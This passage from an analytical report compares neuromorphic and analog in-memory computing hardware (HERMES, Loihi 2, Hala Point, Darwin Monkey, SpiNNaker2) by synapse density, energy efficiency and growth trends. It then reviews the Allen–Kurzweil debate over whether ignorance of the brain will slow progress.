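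Learning can do better, because it adjusts a network to its particular devices. Eryilmaz and colleagues cite studies of edge detection and digit recognition in which a 25% variation between artificial synapses made almost no difference. In another experiment, a small network that recalls stored patterns tolerated a rise in variation from 9% to 60%, but it needed 11 rounds of training instead of one, and its synapses used 54 nanojoules instead of 4. Fixed differences between devices can even help a little, because networks learn better when their synapses start at random strengths, and mismatched devices provide these without a random-number generator.

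This works for differences that stay the same. If a device responds differently each time the chip writes to it, the network has no stable error to learn. Eryilmaz and colleagues found that such variation and the number of levels a device can hold both strongly affect how well a network learns.

Training a network to compensate for mismatch also complicates manufacturing. Developers can copy one set of synaptic strengths to every digital chip of the same design, but strengths that compensate for one analog chip's errors will not work for another. Each analog chip therefore needs its own training or calibration, unless the network can tolerate the whole range of errors.

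### Multiplying inside the memory

In-memory computing does arithmetic inside the memory array instead of moving data to a separate processor. The usual arrangement is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. The device's conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it, represents the strength of a synapse. One calculation works as follows:

1. Converters turn the input numbers into voltages, or into voltage pulses of different lengths, and apply them to the rows.
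2. Each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage across it, by Ohm's law.
3. The currents in each column add together, by Kirchhoff's law.
4. Converters at the edge turn each column's total back into a number.

For column j, the total current is:

I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + …

Suppose two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and their devices on one column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens. Each device multiplies its voltage by its conductance, giving currents of 2 and 3 microamps, and the column carries their sum, 5 microamps. An array of 256 by 256 devices does 65,536 such multiplications at once, while ODIN's shared circuit needs two clock cycles for each synapse. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers often use a pair of devices for each synapse and subtract one current from the other.

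The converters take up space and use energy. An array with n rows and n columns has n² devices but only about n converters on each side, so a larger array needs less converter space and energy per synapse. But larger arrays also have longer wires, and voltage drops along each wire, so less of it reaches the devices at the far end. In an example from Eryilmaz and colleagues, raising the devices' lowest resistance from 10,000 ohms to a million cut the reading error from 20% to under 1%, and the energy from 1 picojoule to 20 femtojoules.

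Shrinking the array makes this harder, because a wire's resistance rises as its cross-section shrinks. The devices then need even higher resistance, so the converters have to measure smaller currents.

### Memristors, phase change and ferroelectrics

A memristor is a two-terminal device that keeps the electrical resistance it is set to. In a crossbar, the smallest possible memristor occupies the crossing of two wires plus the gaps beside them. If wires and gaps are each as wide as the smallest printable feature, F, the device takes up 2F × 2F, or 4F². An SRAM synapse takes up more than 120F², according to Eryilmaz and colleagues, so the best case is about a 30-fold gain in density, or nearly five doublings. Further gains would again depend on reducing F or adding layers.

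Three device families have received much of the attention. The table combines figures from Eryilmaz and colleagues, Katti and colleagues, and tests of IBM's HERMES chip.

| Device | What stores the value | Levels | Writing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive memory | A conducting filament that forms or breaks | About 45 to 1,000 steps, depending on voltage | A few nanoseconds, about 1 picojoule | Varies between devices and between writes |
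| Phase-change memory | Material that is partly crystalline and partly glassy | 3 to 4 bits per synapse on HERMES, using four devices | 125-nanosecond pulses on HERMES | Conductance drifts |
| Ferroelectric diode | The direction of electric polarisation | 3 to 5 bits | Under 10 nanoseconds, under 50 femtojoules per bit | Only small arrays so far |

The number of levels in a resistive memory device can be misleading. The device may have hundreds of distinguishable levels, but a single pulse rarely sets it to the intended one. The controller therefore has to write, read the result and correct it, which takes time and energy.

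Phase-change devices also lose conductance after the controller has set them, following a power law:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

G(t₀) is the conductance at time t₀ after writing, and ν is the drift exponent. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) reports that, without correction for drift, an image-recognition network's accuracy fell within about 1,000 seconds to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories.

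Multiplying all the outputs by one factor corrects the average drift, but not the differences between devices. Suppose two devices have drift exponents of 0.05 and 0.06. After a thousandfold increase in time, the first keeps 71% of its conductance and the second 66%. Applying the same correction to both leaves the first about 3.5% too high and the second about 3.5% too low, and the gap keeps growing.

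Ferroelectric diodes appear to have the best reported performance. Katti and colleagues report that those made from aluminium scandium nitride keep their state for more than ten years and withstand over a billion writes. A billion writes would take about 32 years at one a second, but only about 12 days at a thousand a second. Jariwala, a co-author, helped to develop these diodes, so the comparison with rival devices needs independent confirmation.

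The largest array they describe, from 2025, has 128 by 128 devices and stores 2 kilobytes. They expect that shrinking the diodes to 90 nanometres could give 100 megabytes in a similar area, about 49,000 times as much. Shrinking the features from 10 micrometres to 90 nanometres accounts for a factor of about 12,300, so each diode would also have to store about four bits. Because the diodes conduct current far more easily in one direction, they block stray currents without a separate transistor for every device.

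### What HERMES achieved

IBM's HERMES Project Chip shows how much of this density a complete design retains. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes 64 crossbars of 256 by 256 synapses on a 14-nanometre process. The chip measures 12 by 12 millimetres and holds 4,194,304 synaptic strengths, each stored in four phase-change devices, two for positive values and two for negative.

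The small size of a phase-change device does not by itself make a chip dense. HERMES takes up 34 square micrometres per synapse. Within a single core the figure is 21, still about 30 times the area of a synapse on ODIN, which uses an older process. At HERMES's density, 10^14 synapses would need about 48,600 wafers, compared with 236 for 8-bit synapses in SRAM on A14. However, the SRAM figure leaves out all the circuits that do the calculations, and HERMES can use every synapse at once.

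The converters help explain why. Each core uses 256 of them to read its rows, and the designers made each converter as tall as two memory cells so that the rows would line up. If the cells shrank, the converters would have to get shorter too, or several rows would have to share one and be read in turn. Each converter also needs adjustable settings to cancel its own mismatch.

The synapses were precise enough for useful work. Setting a synapse's strength took up to 30 rounds of pulses and checks, and gave a precision equivalent to between 3 and 4 bits. The team first trained its networks in software with random errors added to the strengths, so that the networks would tolerate the chip's errors. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, HERMES classified 92.81% correctly, compared with 93.67% for the software version. This is good evidence that networks can be trained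 to tolerate variation without retraining them on each chip.

HERMES reaches its headline efficiency of up to 9.76 trillion operations per joule when it handles positive and negative inputs together. The accuracy tests used a more precise mode that handles them in four separate steps and reaches only 2.48 trillion operations per joule. In those tests, an external chip on the circuit board also carried data between the layers of the network. Two years later, *Kernel Approximation using Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) described HERMES on a similar test board with external cooling, power and control.

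Le Gallo and colleagues write that analog chips need denser synapses to compete strongly with digital ones. They suggest placing the memory closer to the transistors, at a finer spacing, or stacking several layers of it. Katti and colleagues also see limited density as one of the chip's main problems, along with variation, and treat the converters' energy use as secondary.

### The chips of 2026

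In July 2026, a team led by Yang Yuchao at Peking University published *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, which describes a 40-nanometre chip that calculates how a shape changes over time. The chip uses controlled drift in some of its memristors as part of the calculation and stores a neural network's connection strengths in others. One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

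The memory and drift arrays cover 0.28 square millimetres and run at 50 megahertz, according to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026). The university reports that the chip was 4 to 36 times faster than other specialised hardware and used 12 to 25 times less power. The team tested it by reconstructing the folded surface of the brain from medical data.

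The phrase "speed of human brain" overstates what the experiment measured, because the 2.12 milliseconds cover only one iteration of a numerical method. Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* that a full reconstruction takes just under half a second. The 478-fold figure in that headline combines hardware measurements with simulations. The result does show that a known device defect can be useful for a task that needs it, but this depends on finding the right task and gives no schedule for improvement.

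In December, researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University reported a memristor chip for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A network of 96 points can be divided in 2^95 ways, or about 4 × 10^28. The chip feeds its analog outputs back as inputs until the voltages settle, with no digital processor directing each step. GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) notes that the prototype worked at room temperature, but that the fastest time, one microsecond, came from a simulation of a larger circuit.

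### Forecasts and products

Mead predicted in 1990 that adaptive analog circuits would exploit advanced silicon more fully than any other approach. The leading examples have instead stayed on older processes. HERMES uses a 14-nanometre process, the Peking University chip uses 40, and BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg, uses 65. Tight research budgets may be part of the reason, since some digital neuromorphic chips also use older processes. But Intel's digital Loihi 2 moved to a 7-nanometre process, and its synapses shrank along with the SRAM that stores them.

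Forecasts for memristors were also too early. In January 2020, Jack Kendall of the start-up Rain Neuromorphics and Suhas Kumar of Hewlett Packard Labs proposed combining digital circuits with analog ones based on memristors. They expected neuromorphic computing to be widespread as early as the middle of the decade, according to AIP Publishing's *Reinventing the Computer* (2020).

By 2026 several large manufacturers, including TSMC and Intel, had offered new kinds of non-volatile memory. Katti and colleagues report that most of these products store a single bit per cell, as digital memory in which a cell only has to distinguish two states. Crossbars that compute with graded values remain further from commercial use than digital neuromorphic chips.

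Katti and colleagues still expect analog and in-memory designs to improve energy efficiency 10- to 100-fold over the next 10 to 20 years. At the rate of Koomey's law since 2000, conventional computing would improve about 13-fold in 10 years and 170-fold in 20. Even if the forecast is right, these devices would roughly continue the existing trend rather than speed it up.

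## How neuromorphic machines have grown since 2014

In 2014, IBM's TrueNorth put a million neurons on one chip. By 2025, the largest digital neuromorphic machine had more than two billion, over 2,000 times as many, but nearly all of that growth came from using more chips.

### Six chips compared

The table covers six research chips. BrainScaleS-2 is the only one with analog neurons.

| Chip | Year | Node | Area (mm²) | Neurons | Synapses | Bits per synapse | Power |
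|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 28 nm | 430 | 1 million | 256 million | 1 | 0.07 W |
| Loihi | 2018 | 14 nm | 60 | 128,000 | 128 million | 1 to 9 | under 1 W in most tests |
| Loihi 2 | 2021 | Intel 4 (7 nm class) | 31 | 1 million | 120 million | 1 to 9 | under 1 W to 2.3 W |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 2022 | 65 nm | 32 | 512 | about 131,000 | 6 | 5.6 W |
| Darwin III | 2022 | 22 nm | 359 | 2.35 million | over 100 million | 1 to 16 | about 2.1 W |
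| SpiNNaker2 | 2024 | 22 nm | – | set by software | set by software | set by software | 0.72 W |

TrueNorth's neuron and synapse counts come from *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*. Electronics360's *IBM seeks customers for neural network breakthrough* gives its area, and IBM (2014) gives its power. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* compares the two Loihi chips. Most of the other specifications come from *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Darwin III. The years for BrainScaleS-2 and SpiNNaker2 are those of publications describing them.

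The power figures are the least comparable. TrueNorth's figure is for one chip running in real time. Katti and colleagues list 2.26 watts for Loihi 2, which equals the maximum power of a 1,152-chip machine divided by its number of chips, so it includes a share of the power used by everything else in the cabinet. TechInsights' *Loihi 2 Advances Spiking R&D* puts the chip itself at under 1 watt. The Darwin III figure is also a share of a large machine's power, but under typical use rather than at maximum. The figures for BrainScaleS-2 and SpiNNaker2 come from Katti and colleagues' review, not from the chips' designers.

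SpiNNaker2 has no fixed number of neurons or synapses. Each chip has 152 small conventional processor cores that run neurons as programs, and most of its storage is 2 gigabytes of separate DRAM (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, *SpiNNaker2*, 2024). Some comparisons list its area as 8.76 square millimetres, but Ma and colleagues note that this is the area of a test chip with only eight cores.

### Synapses followed transistors

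Synapses per chip have not increased. Loihi 2 has fewer than half as many as TrueNorth, but it is a fourteenth of the size. A chip the size of TrueNorth with Loihi 2's synapse density would hold about 1.7 billion. TechInsights reports that Intel used its finer process to halve the size of the chip instead of adding far more transistors, because it expected the first customers to want a small block inside a larger processor.

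Synapses per square millimetre are therefore a better measure:

TrueNorth: 256 million / 430 ≈ 0.6 million per mm²

Loihi 2: 120 million / 31 ≈ 3.9 million per mm²

doubling time = 7 / log₂(6.5) ≈ 2.6 years

This 6.5-fold increase is impressive next to the current pace of SRAM, whose density doubles about every 14 years. But transistor density rose almost as much over the same seven years:

| Chip | Transistors per mm² | Synapses per mm² | Transistors per synapse |
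|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 12.6 million | 0.6 million | 21 |
| Loihi | 35 million | 2.1 million | 16 |
| Loihi 2 | 74 million | 3.9 million | 19 |

The last column divides all the transistors on the chip by its maximum number of synapses. The ratio barely changed, so nearly all the growth in synapse density came from ordinary improvements in chip manufacturing. Frenkel and colleagues reach a similar result by adjusting the chips' synapse densities to the same 65-nanometre process, which reduces Loihi's advantage over TrueNorth from up to 3.7 times the density to at most 1.5 times.

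Designers improved the chips in other ways, using some of the transistors that could have held more synapses to make each synapse more useful. Loihi and Loihi 2 can change their synapses as they run, which TrueNorth cannot, and Loihi 2 lets users program their own neuron models. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip* warns that, because of such differences, the comparison with TrueNorth is not like for like.

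Part of the 6.5-fold gain also came from catching up with the best available process. IBM built TrueNorth at 28 nanometres two years after Intel began production at 22. Intel made Loihi 2 on a pre-production version of its newest process. Once a chip family has caught up, it can improve only as fast as the process does.

Intel has not announced a successor to Loihi 2. In July 2026, Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still presented it as the company's current chip. When the period measured runs from 2014 to 2026, the doubling time for synapse density rises from 2.6 years to about 4.4.

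Newer chips are not always denser. Darwin III is newer than Loihi 2 but has only about 0.28 million synapses per square millimetre, based on the figure of 100 million per chip. That is less than half TrueNorth's density, even though Darwin III is made on a finer process. The comparison is unfair to Darwin III, however, because its synapses can hold up to 16 bits each, compared with one bit in TrueNorth.

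Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than synapse density did up to 2021. Ma and colleagues list 26 picojoules per synaptic operation for TrueNorth and 5.47 for Darwin III, a 4.8-fold improvement in eight years. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every three and a half years, compared with every 2.7 years for computing generally. The rate is approximate because the teams don't all count the same parts of the chip.

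### Why neuron counts mislead

Loihi 2 can have eight times as many neurons as Loihi with slightly less memory per core. Loihi reserved 24 bytes for every neuron. In Loihi 2, neurons and synapses share memory, and the most common neuron model needs a quarter as much. These improvements are useful, but they don't indicate much about how large a network the chip can hold, since synapses take up most of the memory.

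Intel's own figures differ for this reason. At launch, the company advertised "up to 15 times greater resource density", which matches the rise in neurons per square millimetre. Its technical brief lists a twofold gain in synapse density.

The chips with the most neurons have the fewest synapses per neuron. If every neuron is in use, Loihi has 1,000, TrueNorth has 256, Loihi 2 has 120 and Darwin III has about 43. The human brain has roughly 1,200 to 12,000.

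The number of synapses a chip can hold also depends on how many bits each one uses. According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), Loihi has 16 megabytes of synaptic memory, or about 134 million bits, so it can reach 128 million synapses only if each uses one bit. At 9 bits each, it can hold about 15 million, based on Frenkel and colleagues' figures. Loihi 2 has the same maximum synaptic memory, so its 120 million synapses must also use close to one bit each.

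Compression can raise the synapse count again. Loihi 2 can store one set of synapse strengths and reuse it across an image, which increases effective capacity 17-fold in some networks. It can also generate random connections from a single starting number, which increases capacity more than 80-fold. But synapses that share a stored value cannot each learn something different. If a forecast of artificial neurons depends on the brain's capacity to learn, these extra synapses shouldn't count in full.

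### Hala Point and Darwin Monkey

Intel delivered Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in 2024. The machine is about the size of a microwave oven. According to Intel, it contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses a maximum of 2,600 watts.

Darwin Monkey, announced in 2025, has 15 servers with 64 Darwin III chips each, or 960 chips in all. Zhejiang University says it has over two billion neurons and typically uses about 2,000 watts. At 100 million synapses per chip, it has about 96 billion synapses in total.

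The table compares both machines with a single TrueNorth chip. Multiplying the number of chips by the change per chip gives the total.

| Machine | Chips | Neurons per chip | Total neurons | Synapses per chip | Total synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | × 1,152 | × 1.0 | × 1,150 | × 0.43 | × 500 |
| Darwin Monkey | × 960 | × 2.35 | × 2,260 | × 0.39 | × 375 |

By this count, none of Hala Point's growth came from better chips, but the comparison is slightly unfair because its chips are so small. Together they contain 83 times as much silicon as one TrueNorth, with six times as many synapses per square millimetre. Measured in doublings, about 70% of the growth in synapses came from more silicon and 30% from higher density. Darwin Monkey uses about 800 times as much silicon as one TrueNorth, so all its growth in synapses came from more silicon.

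Intel's previous large machine, Pohoiki Springs, had 768 Loihi chips. Hala Point has nearly 12 times as many neurons but, if both machines are filled to their limits, only 1.3 times as many synapses. Comparing neuron counts alone therefore exaggerates the difference in capacity.

Adding chips is relatively easy for the programmer. Brad Aimone of Sandia told The Next Platform that a neural algorithm is laid out across the machine like a circuit, so more chips allow a bigger circuit. But the links between chips are slow, and Intel found that congestion on them limited some applications on Pohoiki Springs. Hala Point can move 3.5 petabytes a second between its cores but only 5 terabytes a second between its chips, or 1/700 as much. Zhejiang's engineers tried to ease the same problem by mounting all 64 chips of a server on one wafer.

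Loihi has no separate memory, so a larger network always needs more chips, which also raises the cost. Intel concludes in its technical brief that the technology's economic viability depends on "significant improvements in the resource density" of the chips. Synapse density is therefore the commercially important measure, and it is the one that has followed the density of ordinary transistors.

SpiNNaker2 avoids this limit by using DRAM. Its makers have produced over 35,000 chips, whose combined 70 terabytes of DRAM could store 7 × 10¹³ synapses at 8 bits each, close to the low estimate for a human brain. The design allows up to 65,000 chips, according to *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024). Using that many synapses is much harder than storing them. At about 80 picojoules for every 16 bits fetched, reading each synapse's strength once a second would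 take 2.8 kilowatts, not counting the power the cores use.

### Watts per neuron

Hala Point uses about 2.3 microwatts per neuron, and Darwin Monkey uses about 0.9. The human brain, which has 86 billion neurons and runs on 20 watts, uses 0.23 nanowatts per neuron. Hala Point therefore uses nearly 10,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain, and Darwin Monkey nearly 4,000 times as much.

Darwin Monkey's advantage over Hala Point mostly disappears when we compare power per synapse instead of per neuron, because both machines use about 20 nanowatts per synapse. Darwin Monkey's figure is also for typical use, while Hala Point's is a maximum. The brain uses at most 0.2 picowatts per synapse, so both machines use at least 100,000 times as much.

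The size of a brain-scale machine depends just as heavily on what we count:

| To match the brain's | Hala Point machines needed | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons | 75 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, about 1 bit each | 781 | 2 megawatts |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, 8 bits each | about 5,400 | 14 megawatts |

A forecast based on neuron count would suggest that the machine needed only 6 more doublings, but the third row requires more than 12. Based on the test described at the start of this report, the first SpiNNaker would have drawn 50 megawatts, so even 14 is an improvement.

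Intel calculates that Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain. If that speed is useful, the gap per neuron falls from 10,000-fold to about 500-fold. But the brain's neurons have more connections and do more complicated things than the simple models on these chips, and adjusting for those differences favours the brain.

The brain's power per neuron is also uncertain. Katti and colleagues give about 2 nanowatts per neuron in grey matter, which would make the gap nine times smaller. But they also put the total power of grey matter at 3 watts, enough for only 1.5 billion neurons at that rate. The whole-brain average of 0.23 nanowatts is more consistent with the usual neuron count.

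### Tests against processors and GPUs

Intel reports that Hala Point achieves over 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule when running a conventional neural network. Katti and colleagues list 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100, a figure obtained by dividing the chip's rated speed by its rated power. By those figures, Hala Point is 2.7 times as efficient.

The test conditions favoured Hala Point. Intel fed random noise to a network with 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons each, or about 30 million neurons in total. The company had first removed nine out of ten connections, leaving 6.2 billion, and only about 10% of the neurons were active at a time. The neuron and connection counts were each less than 5% of the machine's advertised capacity.

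Neuromorphic chips are good at handling sparse activity, so this is a reasonable demonstration. But with a tenth of the connections and a tenth of the neurons active, the machine does only about one in a hundred of the original multiplications, and Intel appears to count the ones it skips. The company advertises 20,000 trillion operations per second, while the machine can process only about 380 trillion synapses and 240 trillion neuron operations per second.

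A GPU should be much more energy-efficient on dense networks, where nothing can be skipped. Counting a multiplication and an addition for each synapse, 380 trillion synapses a second is 760 trillion operations a second. At 2,600 watts, that is about 0.3 trillion operations per joule, roughly a nineteenth of the H100's rating. This is a calculation from maximum figures, not a measurement, and GPUs rarely reach their rated speed, but the gap is probably too large for that to change the result.

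Gonzalez and colleagues measured a smaller network directly. They trained it on a GPU to recognise hand gestures from a camera that reports only changes in the scene. They then ran it on 128 cores of one SpiNNaker2 chip and on two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the older GTX 1070 Ti. SpiNNaker2 used less energy than either GPU when handling one input at a time.

The neuromorphic chip's energy per input did not fall when the researchers gave it several inputs at once. A GPU can fetch a synaptic strength from memory once and use it for a whole batch, which spreads the energy of the fetch over many inputs. The neuromorphic chip may therefore be a good choice for a robot reacting to a camera, which usually cannot wait for a batch, but a poor one for a data centre that can batch inputs from thousands of users.

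In another test, a SpiNNaker2 prototype trained a small network of 410 neurons to read handwritten digits. Training took about as long as on an Intel i5-6500 desktop processor but used about a hundredth of the energy. The network reached 96.6% accuracy with only 1.3% of its possible connections, which let it fit into 64 kilobytes of memory.

Intel's broadest claim is that Loihi systems can use 100 times less energy than ordinary processors and GPUs and run up to 50 times faster. These figures are best cases from several kinds of problem. Intel also notes that Loihi usually draws far less than 1 watt, while conventional processors draw tens to hundreds. But low power alone does not save energy, because a 1-watt chip that takes 100 seconds uses as much energy as a 100-watt chip that takes 1 second.

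Other neuromorphic chips do not clearly beat the H100 on rated efficiency. Katti and colleagues list 6.4 trillion operations per joule for SpiNNaker2, only 13% more than the H100. HERMES performs 2.48 trillion in the mode its designers used for accuracy tests, less than half the H100's figure. BrainScaleS-2 is about 600 times less efficient than the H100, but it uses a much older manufacturing process and its designers built it mainly to imitate neurons.

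Test results can also show little progress between neuromorphic generations. According to Ma and colleagues, TrueNorth takes 5.74 milliseconds to recognise a handwritten digit, and Darwin III takes 5.7 with the same type of network. Darwin III was slightly less accurate, at 99.1% against 99.4%. On CIFAR-10, the set of small images used to test HERMES, it was considerably more accurate, at 90.2% against TrueNorth's 83.4%.

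In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, Aimone expects the hardware's advantage to be clearest at "realistic brain-like scales" rather than in small tests. In the earlier interview, Aimone estimated that a physics simulation would need 20 to 50 neurons for every point on its grid, so a million points would take up to 50 million neurons. A high-resolution simulation might need a billion points, which would take 20 to 50 billion neurons, far more than Hala Point has. Craig Vineyard, who leads the Hala Point team, doesn't expect such machines to replace conventional computers everywhere, but thinks they could take over some of a supercomputer's tasks.

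### One jump or a new curve

Almost everyone in the field agrees that keeping memory next to computation saves energy. They disagree about whether engineers can keep finding such savings, as they did with transistors, or whether this is a one-time gain.

The argument that the brain-like layout offers a one-time gain is based on the energy used to move data. At Nvidia's GTC 2026 conference, its chief scientist Bill Dally said that a 4-bit multiply-and-add takes about 10 femtojoules, while fetching the data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026). Moving the memory next to the arithmetic can eliminate most of the energy used for fetching, but only once, and the 10 femtojoules of arithmetic remain.

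Conventional chips can also get much of the same saving through batching. With B inputs in a batch, the energy per operation is roughly:

energy = 10 + 10,000 / B femtojoules

This is about 10,000 femtojoules for a single input, 110 for a batch of 100 and 20 for a batch of 1,000. Real chips would use more, because they also spend energy on control and on moving results. Nvidia is exploring a second route, stacking memory directly on its processors. If that works, GPUs will have the most valuable part of the neuromorphic design without artificial neurons.

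Katti and colleagues make the best physical case for a new curve. They argue that the energy a conventional computer spends moving data grows roughly with the cube of the system's size, N. Placing memory near the computation reduces this to N², and stacking the memory could bring it close to the N^1.5 that Boahen calculated for stacked machines. The savings would grow with the system, because making it 100 times larger would multiply this energy by a million in a conventional computer, 10,000 with memory near the computation and about 1,000 with stacked memory.

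If these exponents hold, the proportion of energy saved by brain-like design grows with system size. But even at N^1.5, a system 100 times larger uses ten times as much energy per unit, whereas under Dennard scaling each transistor used less energy with every generation. The benefit Katti and colleagues argue for is a slower rise in energy per unit as machines grow, which could be very valuable but differs from Moore's law.

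Gonzalez and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. GPUs suit dense neural networks, so researchers develop dense networks, which attracts more investment in GPUs. Neuromorphic hardware has never had comparable funding, so its slow progress since 2014 may be due more to a lack of money than to physical limits. This argument is plausible and fits the earlier finding that chip companies needed a growing market to pay for more researchers.

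The best reply to the objection that neuromorphic hardware made a one-time gain comes from the history of the transistor. High-k insulators, FinFETs and extreme-ultraviolet light were each one-time inventions too, and together they kept Moore's Law going. Neuromorphic engineers could similarly move from SRAM to denser memory, then to stacked memory, then to analog circuits, but so far they have no record of doing so. Since 2014, digital neuromorphic chips have relied on the same improvements as every other chip.

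If the number of transistors per synapse fell steadily over several generations without a loss of precision, neuromorphic design would be adding a growth rate of its own. Instead, the number went from 21 to 16 and back up to 19. A new memory device could reduce it sharply, but we would need to see at least a few such falls to establish a growth rate.

A one-time gain can still be large. *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 '언컨벤셔널 AI'* (최, 2026) reports that Unconventional AI, a start-up founded in 2025 by the chip designer Naveen Rao and others, aims to cut the energy of AI computing 1,000-fold by using the physics of its circuits directly. Investors put in $475 million about two months after its founding, but the 1,000-fold cut is still only a target. An improvement of that size would take 27 years at the recent rate of Koomey's law, and it is well beyond the 207-fold improvement over the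 H100 that Ho and colleagues estimated as the limit for conventional digital chips.

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has a similarly distant goal. At the SGLang Summit in San Francisco, he said his aim for the coming 10 to 15 years was a different kind of chip design based on the brain, possibly a neuromorphic one, according to *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, December 3, 2026). His benchmark is the brain's 20 watts, compared with AI racks that draw thousands of times more.

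At the recent rate, ordinary computing would become 13 times as efficient in 10 years and 47 times in 15. To close a gap of thousands within that time, Intel would need the new architecture to provide a further gain of between 20-fold and several hundred-fold, assuming a rack and a brain do the same amount of work. None of the neuromorphic chips since TrueNorth has shown a gain that large over GPUs on a full-size AI system.

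## Knowing which features of the brain to build

A company that wants to model a chip on the brain first has to decide which features of the brain to copy. Transistor designers rarely faced a comparable choice, because the industry's roadmaps set numerical targets, even when nobody yet knew how to reach them.

Neuromorphic designers have no specification that lists which features of the brain to build. A real neuron has branching dendrites, thousands of synapses and many kinds of ion channel. Some of these features probably matter for intelligence, while others may only keep the cell alive. If designers leave out a feature that matters, they limit what the chip can do, but every unnecessary feature they include wastes silicon in each artificial neuron.

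In a 2017 paper on whether brain-inspired computing could have its own version of Moore's law, Aimone sees measurement as the main difficulty. A floating-point operation is simple enough to relate to transistor counts and useful in almost any program, but nobody knows the neural equivalent. Counting neurons or synaptic operations is therefore closer to counting transistors than to measuring useful work.

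### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that ignorance about the brain would delay human-level AI for a very long time. Their essay in *MIT Technology Review* was a response to Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps, roughly as follows:

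1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require neuroscience to speed up enormously.
4. Duplicating a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, and neuroscientists know little about that.
5. AI research was far from creating an equivalent from scratch, and it was not improving exponentially.

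Allen and Greaves expected no great acceleration because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them contrasting a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution and the environment have refined every circuit individually. They also thought discovery was irregular, and *Existential risk from AI* quotes their remark that major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

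A reader of Kling's post objected that Newton had made a hopelessly complicated world simpler. A similar theory of the brain could suddenly show which features to build, but nobody can predict when one will come.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both sides. He compared technology to a gas, in which each particle moves unpredictably but the whole obeys precise laws. The history of chips partly supports the idea that technology is predictable in aggregate. But a forecaster needs a quantity to extrapolate, and researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how well they understand the brain. The lack of a unit also weakens the case against Kurzweil because, as AI Impacts points out, without comparable measures of progress it is hard to tell whether slow research will miss a particular date.

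Kurzweil's better argument is that there is less to understand about the brain than its 100 trillion connections suggest. The genome contains the brain's inherited design, which he put at tens of millions of bytes. If the design takes up 50 million bytes, each byte has to account for two million connections, so the same patterns must repeat across much of the wiring.

This is a good answer to the idea that evolution specified every circuit separately, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to work out, because a short set of instructions can produce a very complicated result. It also leaves out what the brain learns. Kurzweil accepted that experience adds a significant amount of information, but replied that AI systems can learn too.

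In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) illustrates the complexity brake with a comparison to space travel. As rockets improved enough to leave the solar system, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Similarly, as chips approached one transistor for every neuron in the brain, neuroscientists were learning how much more a neuron does than a transistor.

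The comparison works only if the goal is to copy the whole brain. New details about neurons need not make a useful machine harder to build, just as discovering distant galaxies did not make the Moon harder to reach. Loeb accepts part of this, since he expects networks of "1950s style neurons" to make whole professions obsolete.

Allen and Greaves were right that detailed neuroscience would not soon supply the software. Kurzweil was right to expect rapid progress, but the enormous progress in AI since 2011 has come from building it from scratch, which Allen and Greaves considered unpromising, and has owed little to the brain studies that Kurzweil thought would guide it. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* that most AI still uses extremely simple units inherited from early neural-network theory. The complexity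 brake is therefore a weaker argument against AI in general than against brain-like hardware, whose designers must know what to copy.

### How complicated one neuron is

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, estimated a neuron's complexity from the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They used an existing computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The simulation divides the dendrites into many small compartments, each with a range of ion channels. The experiment had three steps:

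1. They sent random spikes to the simulated cell's synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes.
2. They gave the same input to an artificial network and trained it to predict, for each millisecond, whether the cell would fire.
3. They varied the size of the network to find one that predicted well.

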